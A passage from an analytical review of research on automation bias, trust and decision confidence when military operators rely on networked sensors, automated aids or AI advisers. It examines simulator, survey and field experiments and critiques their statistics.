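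In one mission, the stand-alone platoon warned the integrated platoon that enemy vehicles had escaped from a village about two miles to the south. When the warning arrived, the vehicles were already among the integrated platoon's positions. The accuracy scores don't reflect this delay, because they compare a report with what the enemy was doing when a soldier observed it. A commander who learned from such scores that nine in ten reports are accurate could be far too confident in an icon's current position.

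#### What the radio added

Some of the attacks planted false sightings, doctored images and misleading instructions. Soldiers spotted these quickly, probably because few people had the devices and users could check with each other by voice. Intermittent loss of service was harder to recognise as an attack, because hills, distance and broken equipment also interrupted the network.

Once soldiers believed that an attacker had compromised a device, they stopped using it and followed events on the radio. Their reports became slightly less complete and less prompt. The switch shows what they relied on, but nobody recorded how confident they were before or after it. It also shows the value of a second channel. If the network had been their only source, the soldiers could not have exposed the false reports in voice conversation or fallen back on the radio.

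Direct observation may also help soldiers understand a situation. Bowman and Thomas compared day and night missions on three dates. On one date, soldiers in both platoons found the situation significantly easier to understand at night, rating it 1.72 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 4 (very difficult), compared with 2.22 by day. That night, soldiers had moved close enough to watch the enemy, and the sensors also supplied excellent pictures. Bowman and Thomas think this combination explains the result, but they looked for an explanation after seeing the numbers and can't separate the effect of the soldiers' own view from that of the better pictures.

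### More reports and more sharing

A computer game gives a cleaner test of information quantity. In a simulated manhunt, 24 civilian employees of a US Army laboratory moved four units around a grid to capture hidden targets. They received one, five or nine reports about each target. Half of the reports named the correct square, and the rest were off by one square.

Extra reports could have helped people catch targets faster. If one report puts a target at C7 and another puts it at C9, the target must be at C8. If errors are equally likely in all four directions, a single report justifies 50% confidence in the square it names, and two reports of the same square justify 80%. A computer program that combined the reports perfectly caught targets much faster with five or nine reports than with one. People, however, took about 19 seconds per target with one report and 21 seconds with five or nine,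 a difference that was not significant.

The experimenters didn't ask players how sure they were of a location. More reports may have raised their confidence without improving their play, or the extra reading may have left them confused and less sure.

In a second version of the game, played by 28 pairs of Californian students, one player read the intelligence and the other moved the units. In some pairs, each player saw only the information for their own role, while in others both players saw everything. Seeing everything did not significantly change how fast pairs caught targets, but it lowered players' ratings of their own situational awareness from 3.32 to 3.04 out of 4, and their trust in their partner from 3.76 to 3.42.

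The experimenters acknowledged that the awareness ratings may have reflected confidence instead of awareness. If so, extra information made players less confident while their results stayed about the same. Perhaps players who could see their partner's information began to second-guess their partner's decisions.

The game also varied what players knew about their sources. One source was right 90% of the time and the other 10%. Pairs took 11.2 seconds per target when labels gave these figures correctly, 13.2 with no labels and 17.0 when the labels were swapped. Only the swapped labels made a significant difference, so false labels slowed players more than correct labels helped them. Players also rated their awareness lower with swapped labels than with correct ones. They had some chance to notice the problem because their units kept arriving at empty squares, but a commander who never learns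 whether a report was correct doesn't get that warning.

#### Who can talk to whom

Norwegian researchers Bakken, Haerem and Ruud (2006) found a similar drop in self-rated awareness among military personnel in *Hierarchy or Network in Military Command Organizations*. They put 79 people through crises in the Network Centric Warfare Learning Lab, a computer simulation with several levels of command. In three of the six runs, headquarters and units could communicate only up and down the chain of command. In the other three, the researchers encouraged everyone to communicate with everyone else.

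Participants in the open network rated their situational awareness lower and their tasks as less "analysable", meaning they saw less chance of solving them with known methods. The scenario was equally uncertain in both cases, so Bakken and colleagues infer that the command structure changed how uncertain people felt. Network-centric doctrine predicts the opposite, at least for perceived awareness.

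In the open network, operational headquarters rated the mission more successful than the tactical units below them did, whereas in the hierarchy the two levels largely agreed. Bakken and colleagues suggest that units in the network took on one another's problems, while headquarters received fewer requests for help. Senior commanders may therefore feel more confident simply because they hear about fewer problems.

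These results are preliminary. The participants supplied all the ratings, and Bakken and colleagues did not compare them with how the missions went. People in the same run experienced the same events, so six runs provide much less evidence than 79 separate people would. The hierarchical runs also banned spoken communication, which may itself have affected the ratings.

### Inconsistent data and incomplete maps

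Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory varied the quality of information instead of its quantity, changing how consistent, timely and relevant the data were. *Exploring Cognitive Aspects of Command and Control* (Ockerman, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2012) summarises their 2007 experiment, in which a team of six handled a simulated long-range strike. Consistency affected the accuracy of decisions most, both alone and in combination with timeliness. Less consistent data also raised mental effort and the sense of time pressure, and late data raised frustration.

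Ockerman and colleagues report no measure of confidence, and they call their results preliminary. A team in this experiment would have been right to feel more confident when the data were consistent, but the same habit would make a team overconfident on a network where reports agree only because they are copies.

What people choose to check is also indirect evidence of what they believe. Chia (2005), in *Countering Positive Confirmation Biases in Command Teams*, studied confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports what one already thinks. The Singaporean military wanted to know whether this bias would affect command teams working together over a network, although the 48 officers in the main experiment sat around one table with laptops.

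The officers worked in teams of four and took charge of an armoured brigade whose commander had just died. A map of 64 squares showed some enemy tanks, and the briefing encouraged them to think these were the only ones. They had one drone flight left and could photograph ten squares before deciding whether to attack or withdraw. Each officer made a plan, then the team agreed on one.

Chia's index of bias ran from +10, if every photograph went to tanks already on the map, to −10, if all went to places where undetected tanks might be. The 144 individual plans averaged 3.78, or about seven photographs of known tanks for every three elsewhere. The officers assigned about eight out of ten photographs to the known tanks when those tanks were close, and about six when the tanks were far away.

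Chia counted any average above zero as bias, but there are good reasons to photograph known tanks, especially close ones. When judging remedies, Chia assumed that a split of 70 to 30 was adequate. That split scores +4, so by this standard the average officer wasn't biased. However, more than 40 of the 144 plans devoted all or nearly all of the photographs to known tanks. Those officers would have learned a lot about the icons already on their map but almost nothing about whether the map was complete. A second source used this way can correct commission errors but will rarely prevent omission errors.

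Chia also tried showing teams how their individual plans overlapped, or a combined version of all four, before they agreed on a final plan. The evidence that this helped met only a lenient standard that allows a 25% chance of a false positive, instead of the usual 5%. Chia did not ask officers how sure they were that the map was complete, so their choice of squares only roughly indicates their confidence.

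### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have compared how confident people are in their decisions when they receive information only through a network and when they receive the same information plus a direct view or a second channel. A recent or restricted military trial may have done so. The trials described above varied the quality of a single source, the amount of information or who could see it.

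McGuinness and Ebbage's *Assessing Human Factors in Command and Control* describes a British trial with a similar structure. Pairs of military participants led a simulated reconnaissance operation twice, once with all communication by voice radio and once with digital systems. McGuinness and Ebbage assessed workload and situational awareness. This design can show what digital equipment changes, but comparing radio with a digital system is different from removing an operator's only means of checking that system.

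Research on civilians suggests that a network-only group could, surprisingly, turn out underconfident. In an online experiment, 4,489 people in Britain and the United States responded 17% less to information a partner had gathered than to equally good information they had gathered themselves. If officers do the same, they will be less sure of an icon than of an equally reliable sighting of their own.

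A suitable experiment would have to separate two things that usually come together. A second channel gives the operator a way around faults in the network, and it often brings another sighting as well. The experimenters could vary these independently. With the ridge example's figures (even starting odds, observers who are right 90% of the time and an independent 10% chance of a fault in each channel), Bayes' rule gives the confidence that operators should have when everything they receive indicates "hostile":

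| What the operator receives | Justified confidence that the contact is hostile |
|---|---|
| One scout's report over the network | 86% |
| The same report over the network and a separate radio | 90% |
| Two scouts' reports, both over the network | 93% |
| Two scouts' reports, one over the network and one over a separate radio | 97% |
| One scout's report over the network, plus the operator's own sighting | 98% |

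Operators who hear the same scout's report over both the network and the radio should be only about four points more confident than those who receive it over the network alone. If their confidence rises by ten points, they are probably treating the radio report as independent evidence. The experiment would also need to include cases where the two channels disagree. Faults would make them conflict for about one contact in ten when both carry the same scout's report, and justified confidence in those cases would drop to 50%. Without these cases, it would seem that a second channel can only raise confidence.

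For each contact, operators would answer two questions: how likely it is to be hostile, and how likely their decision to fire or wait is to be right. The experimenters would have to define in advance which decisions count as right. Suitable methods already exist. McGuinness's *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)* describes a technique in which participants judge statements about the situation true or false and rate their confidence in each answer. Adams-White, Wheatcroft and Jump (2018) measured accuracy, confidence and how well the two matched in people playing naval air-defence operators.

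To avoid the problems of the trial with two platoons, every operator should work under every condition, in varying order, with equally reliable devices and the same rate of deliberate faults. Each should make many decisions. Fifty decisions would measure one operator's accuracy only to within about ten percentage points. With 40 operators making fifty decisions each, the margin for the whole group would fall to about two points, or somewhat more if operators differ widely in skill.

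Another condition would connect the experiment to automation bias. Operators would see an icon on the network and could call a scout on a separate radio, but the call would take 30 seconds. Contradictory evidence would then be available to anyone who looked for it, as the usual definition of automation bias requires. The experimenters could see whether the operators who felt surest were the least likely to call, and how often they were wrong when they didn't call.

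## Do people defer more to an algorithm than to a human analyst?

In the best-known experiments on automation bias, a computer told people what to do, and instruments on the same screen would have shown them when it was wrong. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes one with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. The experiment compared a computer with gauges, so it can't show whether people defer more to algorithms than to other people. Later experiments tested that by attributing the same advice to either an AI or a human analyst.

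### The computer against the gauges

Each student flew eight simulated flights, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said the gauges and map were always accurate.

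Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction in another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid helped because its correct prompts drew attention to events that people often missed on their own.

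The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its accuracy. It correctly announced 94% of events, but their average estimate was 81%. Commission errors were more common among students who thought the aid made their responses more accurate (a correlation of 0.59) or took responsibility off them (0.66). Nobody asked the students how sure they were when they pressed a button.

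In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind than people working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction also made no significant difference.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that a real fire would also show on five other indicators. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they said the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

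These pilots may not have been confident that the alert was right. Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt himself before he doubts the computer. If so, low confidence in his own grasp of the situation would lead to the same commission error as high confidence in the machine, and we can't tell from the shutdowns alone which was the cause.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe another experiment with airline-style cockpits in *Automation Bias*. Making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it.

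### Do people prefer the computer when they see both?

The students in the simulator may have seen what the gauges showed and dismissed it, or they may never have looked. To find out, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which they were flying an airliner, heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students decided which engine to shut down under 18 sets of conditions, which included how reliable each source was. In one set, the computer was right 50% of the time and the gauges 80%.

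The students showed no overall preference for the computer, averaging 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). They usually followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people made commission errors in the simulator mainly because they did not check the gauges, which is the weak form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. This is probably not the whole explanation, because later experiments found that some people check the contradictory information and discount it, and that others look at it without taking it in.

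Two further scenarios suggest that the errors also arose because people tended to follow whichever source called for action. In one, 61 students had to decide whether to shut down a nuclear reactor when the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether it was overheating. Students followed the computer in about 68% of their decisions when it raised the alarm, and the gauges in about 69% when the gauges raised it. The other scenario, about a car with possible engine trouble, gave a similar result, especially when stopping was safe.

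The simulator's aid always prompted students to act, so some of the 65% error rate may reflect a preference for action rather than for computers. A red icon on a commander's map also prompts action more than an empty area does. If the same preference applies there, the commander may give the icon too much weight whether it came from software or a scout.

### The same advice from an "AI" or a "human analyst"

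Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, directly compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a human analyst. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to identify an aircraft as belonging to their own country's military or an adversary's by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

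After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, participants had ten more rounds with only 7 or 10 seconds to look at each aircraft. Part of the aircraft was hidden, and in the harder rounds one of the three features could be completely covered. Participants gave an answer, then usually received a recommendation from a "team member" and could keep or change their answer. For comparison, in some rounds they received no advice and could not change their answer.

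The experimenters described the team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said that it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. They decided at random whether its advice was right, so its accuracy did not depend on how it was described. Apart from chance, any difference in how people responded must therefore have come from the descriptions.

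In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice, and did so more often when the adviser was well tested. They deferred more to the human than to the AI when the adviser was well tested, but more to the AI when the adviser was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an inexperienced analyst, who might be very prone to error.

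The differences were modest. Among participants who got every practice round right, about 24% changed their answer after advice from a well-tested human, 20% after advice from a well-tested AI and 16% after advice from an AI still in testing. This is decent evidence that people don't always defer more to a machine than to a human.

Difficulty also had a modest effect, with participants changing their answers about 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. These rounds most resemble relying on a sole networked source, because participants couldn't fully check the advice against the picture. The resemblance is partial, since they could still see the rest of the aircraft and had already formed their own view.

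#### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They measured AI background with an index that combined a short quiz with questions about people's familiarity with AI and experience of using it. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% for those with the most.

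They interpret the low starting point as algorithm aversion and the peak as automation bias, and compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. However, the rate at which people change their answers can't establish either error, because each change may correct a mistake or replace a right answer with a wrong one, whether people change 16% of their answers or 25%.

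Better evidence comes from participants who got fewer than three of the five practice rounds right. As their AI background increased, the share of their relevant changes that replaced a wrong answer with a right one rose from around 50% to nearly 70%. People who knew more about AI therefore seem to have been better at choosing when to accept its advice. But few participants knew much about AI. About three-quarters scored below 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions fully correctly. The estimates for people with the most background therefore depend on a small part of the sample.

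#### Skill in place of confidence

What Horowitz and Kahn call self-confidence in their experiment was actually the number of practice rounds a participant got right. Participants who got none right later changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got five right.

Practice scores probably affected confidence, because participants saw how well they were doing. But the scores also measure skill. A skilled participant may keep an answer because the wing shape clearly supports it, even without feeling especially sure, while an unskilled one may keep a bad answer with great confidence. The experimenters did not ask participants how likely each answer was to be right, so we can't tell from the results whether anyone was overconfident.

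On average, participants got 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50%. Many had almost no basis of their own for rejecting the advice they later received.

### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took the same test in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The paper considers whether pressure to decide quickly might make future officers rely too much on AI, or whether their training might make them more careful with it.

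The cadets changed their answers less often than the public, and they paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was:

| How often participants changed their answer | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Human adviser | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Well-tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

Neither the public nor the cadets clearly deferred more to an algorithm than to a human. Calling the adviser an AI raised the rate of deference by one percentage point among the public and by less than half a point among cadets. The only statistically significant difference within either group was between the cadets' responses to well-tested advisers and their responses to advisers still in testing.

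Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was sensible given what the cadets knew, since testing is normally a reason to rely on an adviser. In this experiment, though, the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The result therefore shows that cadets take account of a claim about quality, but not whether they would rely on an adviser to the right degree if its accuracy varied.

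The rates in the table also conflict with others in the same paper. In its summary statistics, the public changed 23% of their answers and the cadets 14%, but its discussion gives 11.6% and 6.5%. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. The higher figure for the public matches the 23% in the original nine-country survey, so the lower rates may use a different set of trials or a different denominator. The comparison between the groups is safer to rely on than any of the individual rates, because cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the public in both sets of figures.

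#### How often people followed wrong advice

In the paper's main result, cadets showed automation bias in 3.9% of the trials analysed and the public did in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues counted a trial as automation bias if a participant changed their answer to match wrong AI advice. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

The paper reports selecting trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But it counts 516 trials, about as many as one would expect if every easy round with AI advice had been included, whether the advice was right or wrong. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 524 such rounds. Roughly half of these would have contained correct advice, which could not have led anyone into a commission error.

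The error rates are higher when the denominator includes only trials with wrong advice. They rise again if it includes only trials in which wrong advice contradicted a right first answer, because this leaves out people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no right answer to abandon. The last row below is based on an estimate of the number of those trials, which assumes participants were as accurate in the easy rounds as during practice, when the public got 52% right and the cadets 77%.

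| Trials included | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All easy rounds with AI advice | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) | 20 of 516 (3.9%) |
| Wrong advice only (assumed to be half) | 143 of 796 (18%) | 20 of 258 (8%) |
| Wrong advice that contradicted a right first answer (estimate) | 143 of about 414 (35%) | 20 of about 199 (10%) |

A statistical model in the paper supports the middle row. After adjusting for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate that wrong AI advice misled cadets 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%). The difference was statistically significant, although the cadets made only 20 such errors in total.

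The last row is a rough estimate, because practice rounds had no time limit and participants were probably less accurate in the timed rounds. But it comes closest to measuring how often wrong advice makes someone give up a correct judgment. In this young public sample, that may happen about one time in three, far more often than the headline figure of 9% suggests.

#### Did both groups reject good advice?

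Kahn and colleagues also report that the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%. They conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias and that the cadets were no less prone to it, but the numbers don't seem to support this.

About 258 of the cadets' trials would have included correct advice. Because each trial had only two possible answers, cadets could reject correct advice only when their first answer was wrong. That would have happened about 59 times at their practice accuracy of 77%, and only about 129 times even if they had guessed every time. Yet the paper counts 229 rejections of correct advice. For the public it counts 718, also many more than the roughly 398 wrong first answers expected from guessing.

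The likely explanation is that these counts include people who were already right, received matching advice from the AI and kept their answer, which isn't algorithm aversion. Without data on individual trials, it's impossible to tell how often either group rejected good advice they needed, or which group did so more often.

### Why the cadets made fewer errors

The West Point result is encouraging for armies that plan to use AI, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The academy selects its students, who may have differed from the public before they arrived. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish the cause. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates what the experiment shows.

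The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, so they had less reason to defer. Suppose participants believed that the adviser was right 70% of the time and that its errors were independent of their own. If the adviser contradicted a cadet who was right 77% of the time, Bayes' rule would still give the cadet's answer a 59% chance of being right, so the cadet should keep it. In the same situation, the answer of a member of the public who was right 52% of the time would have a 32% chance of being right, so that person should switch. If the adviser turned out to be wrong, this experiment would count the switch as automation bias, even though accepting the advice was reasonable.

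The statistical model included practice scores, which had no significant effect on how often people followed wrong advice. Skill could still be an explanation. Skilled people are less likely to give up a right answer, but they also start with more right answers to give up, and these effects could cancel out in a model that includes every trial with wrong advice.

Carelessness could also look like deference. A participant who pressed buttons at random would start with the right answer half of the time and abandon it in half of those cases, and so would appear to show automation bias in 25% of trials with wrong advice. The public's rate was about 18%. Most participants probably did read the advice, but accuracy in practice was 52%, which suggests that many either hadn't learned the task or weren't trying hard. Participants could not revise their answers in the rounds without advice, so those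 rounds can't be used to measure how often people change their minds anyway.

The groups differed in other ways too. The public came from nine countries, and 57% were women, compared with 28% of the cadets. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. This argument is good for the picture task but weaker for how people respond to the word "AI", which may have meant something different to participants by 2025.

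Cadets are also not typical soldiers. Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets had no combat experience, and finishing the survey earned them 0.1% of the points in a course. An officer deciding whether to fire would have far more reason to check the information, but perhaps less time.

### Trust in AI among cadets and officers

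Attitudes to AI explain little of the difference between the groups. On a 0-to-1 index of agreement with seven statements about AI, cadets averaged 0.61 and the young public 0.59, yet wrong advice misled the public more than twice as often. In the statistical model, index scores did not significantly predict whether people followed wrong advice.

Although the averages were similar, cadets and the public differed in some of their opinions about AI. Cadets were more likely to see many beneficial uses for it, but also more likely to call it dangerous. Among the public, those who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, whereas among cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

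In the larger nine-country survey, participants with above-average trust in AI changed their answers substantially more often when the AI was described as well tested. The description made less difference to participants with below-average trust. This suggests that an officer who distrusts AI in general may pay little attention to evidence that a particular system works well.

Paul Lushenko has studied such attitudes in the US military, publishing a study of cadets' views on AI and future war with Robert Sparrow in 2024 and a conjoint experiment on trust in 2025, in which people judged hypothetical options that differed in several features at once. According to Kahn and colleagues, this work shows that some military respondents trust AI in theory but hold a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". That fits the cadets' answers at West Point. Both concern trust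 in AI as a technology, however, and the students in the flight simulator showed that people can rely heavily on a system they underrate.

### What a changed answer leaves out

The rate of wrong changes at West Point was much lower than the 65% commission rate in the flight simulator. One likely reason is that West Point participants committed to an answer before they received any advice, so changing it meant admitting a mistake. In the simulator, the aid often told students what to do before they had looked at the gauges. A network is usually more like the simulator. The commander at the ridge sees a red icon without first making an independent judgment of what is there, and may defer to it more than the West Point results suggest.

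Experience with the adviser may also matter. Students using the simulator saw its aid perform correctly dozens of times before and between its failures. In the aircraft test, participants had only a one-sentence description of each adviser. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. If that holds for military networks, operators will be most vulnerable to a rare error in a system that has worked reliably for months.

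The aircraft test also could not measure omission errors. Every participant saw an aircraft and had to classify it, so nobody could overlook one because the AI had failed to report it. In the simulator, the aid did the clearest damage through omission errors, raising the share of missed events from 3% to 41%. A low rate of following wrong advice does not show that cadets would search an area where an AI had reported nothing.

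Finally, confidence can change a lot while the answer stays the same. Suppose a cadet is 90% sure that an aircraft is friendly, and the AI then wrongly identifies it as an enemy. If the cadet's confidence drops to 60%, he or she will probably keep the right answer, and researchers will count that as resisting the advice. But a commander whose confidence fell that far might delay a decision or ask for help.

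The effect of agreement is even harder to detect. In about half of the rounds with advice, the adviser agreed with the participant's first answer. If that answer was wrong, the participant's confidence might have risen from 60% to 95% without any change that the experimenters would count. The same could happen at the ridge if the commander already suspects a tank is there and a mistaken red icon appears to confirm it.

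## When do operators distrust a network, and what if they have no alternative?

People often keep using a system they distrust because they doubt they could do better without it. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray explained this in terms of an operator's trust in an automatic controller and confidence in their own ability to do the job by hand. That confidence is about skill, so it differs from decision confidence.

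### Trust against self-confidence

Lee and Moray's volunteers ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could switch between automatic and manual control. The experimenters introduced faults and tracked changes in the volunteers' trust and in which mode they used. In general, volunteers used automatic control when their trust in the automation exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control otherwise, although some favoured one mode regardless.

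Suppose an operator rates their trust in an automatic pump at 7 out of 10 and their own skill at 5, so they leave the pump on automatic. If a fault then lowers their trust to 4, they take over. A novice whose trust also falls from 7 to 4, but who rates their own skill at 3, would still leave the pump on automatic.

The comparison can go wrong if either belief is mistaken. Kraus et al. (2019) point out in *The More You Know* that drivers who distrust an automated car may keep control even when the car would drive more safely. People who reject correct advice from an AI may be making the same mistake.

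The commander at the ridge has no manual control to switch to. The soldiers at Fort Benning who abandoned compromised devices still had a radio. Without the icon, this commander knows only that half of the contacts in the area are hostile. The icon is better than nothing even if the commander suspects that the network has a 40% fault rate, because the commander can still be 74% sure that the icon is correct.

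Distrust can still change what the commander does. Suppose that hitting a friendly vehicle would be four times as bad as letting an enemy one go. The commander should then fire only when at least 80% sure that the contact is hostile. At a suspected fault rate of 10%, the commander is 86% sure and fires. At 40%, or any rate above 25%, the commander waits. A small loss of trust can therefore stop an attack if it pushes the suspected fault rate past 25%, while a larger loss that doesn't cross that threshold leaves the decision unchanged.

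Waiting helps if a fresh report may arrive or the vehicle may move into view. Otherwise the commander has decided not to fire, with the same evidence as before.

### How trust falls and recovers

In Lee and Moray's model, trust at any moment depended on earlier trust, on how well the plant was performing and on whether a fault had occurred. Trust therefore dropped after a fault and recovered gradually. Small faults could reduce trust a lot, and larger ones reduced it further, but by less than their size would suggest.

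As an invented example of how trust recovers, suppose it normally sits at 80 out of 100, a fault lowers it by 30 points, and each trouble-free trial leaves 70% of the previous shortfall. Trust falls to 50, then rises to 59, 65, 70 and 73 over four trouble-free trials, so the operator is still wary after the fourth.

Whether such a drop in trust is excessive depends on what the error reveals. A commander who has seen 290 correct icons out of 300 should hardly react to one more mistake, which lowers the network's accuracy from 96.7% to 96.3%. But if the mistake suggests that an intruder has entered the network, its past accuracy may no longer apply, and a sharp fall in trust is reasonable.

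The plant's operators could watch it working properly again. An officer whose only source is a network may never learn whether most icons were right, and so may not get the experience that would restore trust. The same lack of feedback hides errors, so trust could stay too low for months after one notorious mistake, or too high because nobody discovered the others.

The type of error also affects trust. *Type of automation failure* (2004), a thesis on automated decision aids, found that false alarms reduced trust significantly more than missed events did. It also confirmed that people often underestimate a system's reliability, as Skitka's students did with their cockpit aid. On a military map, a false alarm would be a red icon where the company finds an empty field. If officers react the same way, a network that shows nonexistent vehicles will lose their trust faster than one that omits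 real ones, even if the omissions are more dangerous.

### When an enemy may have altered the data

Unlike a mechanical fault such as a broken pump, data altered by an enemy is meant to look normal. In *The Effect of External Safeguards on Human-Information System Trust*, a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, Fields (2001) studied how military personnel respond to this threat in two experiments. Participants could check the network against another source in the first experiment but not in the second.

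#### With a second source

Fields recruited 56 operators from the crews of AWACS aircraft, which watch the airspace by radar. Each operator directed simulated armed drones to identify incoming aircraft and shoot down hostile ones. Fields told the operators that the drone system was 100% accurate, but that its information crossed a network an enemy might attack. They could ask a simulated AWACS aircraft to verify any identification. Fields treated acting on an identification without asking for verification as trusting behaviour.

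About half of the operators received two false identifications, one of a friendly aircraft as hostile and one of a hostile aircraft as friendly. Fields also varied the stated effectiveness of the team protecting the network, which was either 90% or 60%.

Few operators asked for much verification, and the statistics in the thesis imply that 36 of the 55 people analysed never asked for any. Twenty operators shot down the friendly aircraft that the display labelled hostile. Three became suspicious of a false identification, asked about it and learned the truth.

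Operators lost 5 points for each request and 100 for destroying a friendly aircraft, so asking about a "hostile" aircraft before firing was worthwhile whenever the chance that it was friendly exceeded 5%. Some operators explained afterwards that they had been too busy to ask or had forgotten that they could. Whether operators asked therefore depended on workload and memory as well as trust.

Operators who put more trust in computers in operational settings were less likely to ask. The odds of asking fell by about two-thirds with each extra point on a five-point trust scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.069). The false identifications had no significant effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

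#### Without one

For the second experiment, Fields recruited 38 Air Force officers, simplified the task and removed the outside check. The officers controlled missile sites. Before firing at an aircraft that appeared hostile, they rated their confidence in its identity from 1 to 5. They could compare its icon with automatic messages from radar sites, but both came through the same computer system. For about half of the officers, both the icon and the messages identified four friendly aircraft as hostile.

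This is one of the few experiments in which military personnel rated their confidence while depending on a network that might be giving them false information. The false identifications made almost no difference to their average confidence (p = 0.965). Fields concluded that perceiving an attack on the network did not seem to affect officers' trust.

The design can't support such a broad conclusion. Every officer received a message about an attempted attack, so the experiment compared officers who then saw false data with officers who then saw only genuine data. If the message itself made everyone less confident, the comparison would not reveal it.

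Fields used each officer's mean confidence rating across the whole 23-aircraft game, so an officer's confidence could have fallen after they discovered the first mistake without changing the mean much. The thesis also doesn't compare ratings for false identifications with ratings for genuine ones, so it can't show whether any officer sensed a difference.

The officers may not have given honest ratings either, because the ratings determined their scores. A higher rating won more points if the identification was right and lost more if it was wrong. If the gains and losses were equal, an officer who was 60% sure would do best by choosing the top rating. With 5 points won or lost at the top rating and 1 at the lowest, the officer would gain an average of 1 point per aircraft at the top rating and 0.2 at the lowest. The ratings did cluster near the top, and Fields acknowledges that some officers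 may have chosen them to maximise their score.

Officers told that their network's defender was 97% effective were, if anything, less confident than those told 57% (p = 0.077). Fields had predicted the opposite and suggests that the higher rating raised expectations that the system then failed to meet. The officers may instead have found the warning more believable because it came from the defender they had been told was highly effective. The result could also be due to chance. Fields accidentally left out the question meant to check whether officers remembered the defender's rating.

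The two experiments shouldn't be read as a comparison between having a second source and having none, because the participants, the task and the measure all differed. Participants in the first experiment didn't rate their confidence in each target, and those in the second had no way to ask for verification.

### A warning with nothing wrong

Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, followed up Fields's work at the same institute and separated the warning from any real fault. The 40 participants were graduate students at the institute, most of them officers, and university students training to become officers. They directed simulated aircraft against an attacking force, and could either accept software's recommendations for where to send each aircraft or direct the aircraft themselves.

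Before the main session, half of the participants read that an attack on the system had apparently affected its recommendations, and that tests showed their effectiveness and reliability had dropped by about 15%. The briefing said the map display seemed to be working correctly. In fact, Daly had altered nothing. Half of each group also had about two and a half times as many aircraft to manage.

Trust had averaged about 5 out of 6 after training. These were the results after the main session:

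| Condition | Average trust (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, light load | 4.72 | 82% |
| No warning, heavy load | 4.90 | 84% |
| Warning, light load | 3.54 | 42% |
| Warning, heavy load | 3.38 | 62% |

The warning reduced trust by more than a point and, under a light load, halved the use of recommendations that were as good as before. Taking over may still have been sensible if participants believed that the recommendations were now only 85% reliable and that they could do better themselves. Daly doesn't report whether those who took over fought better or worse, so the experiment can't show that they distrusted the system too much.

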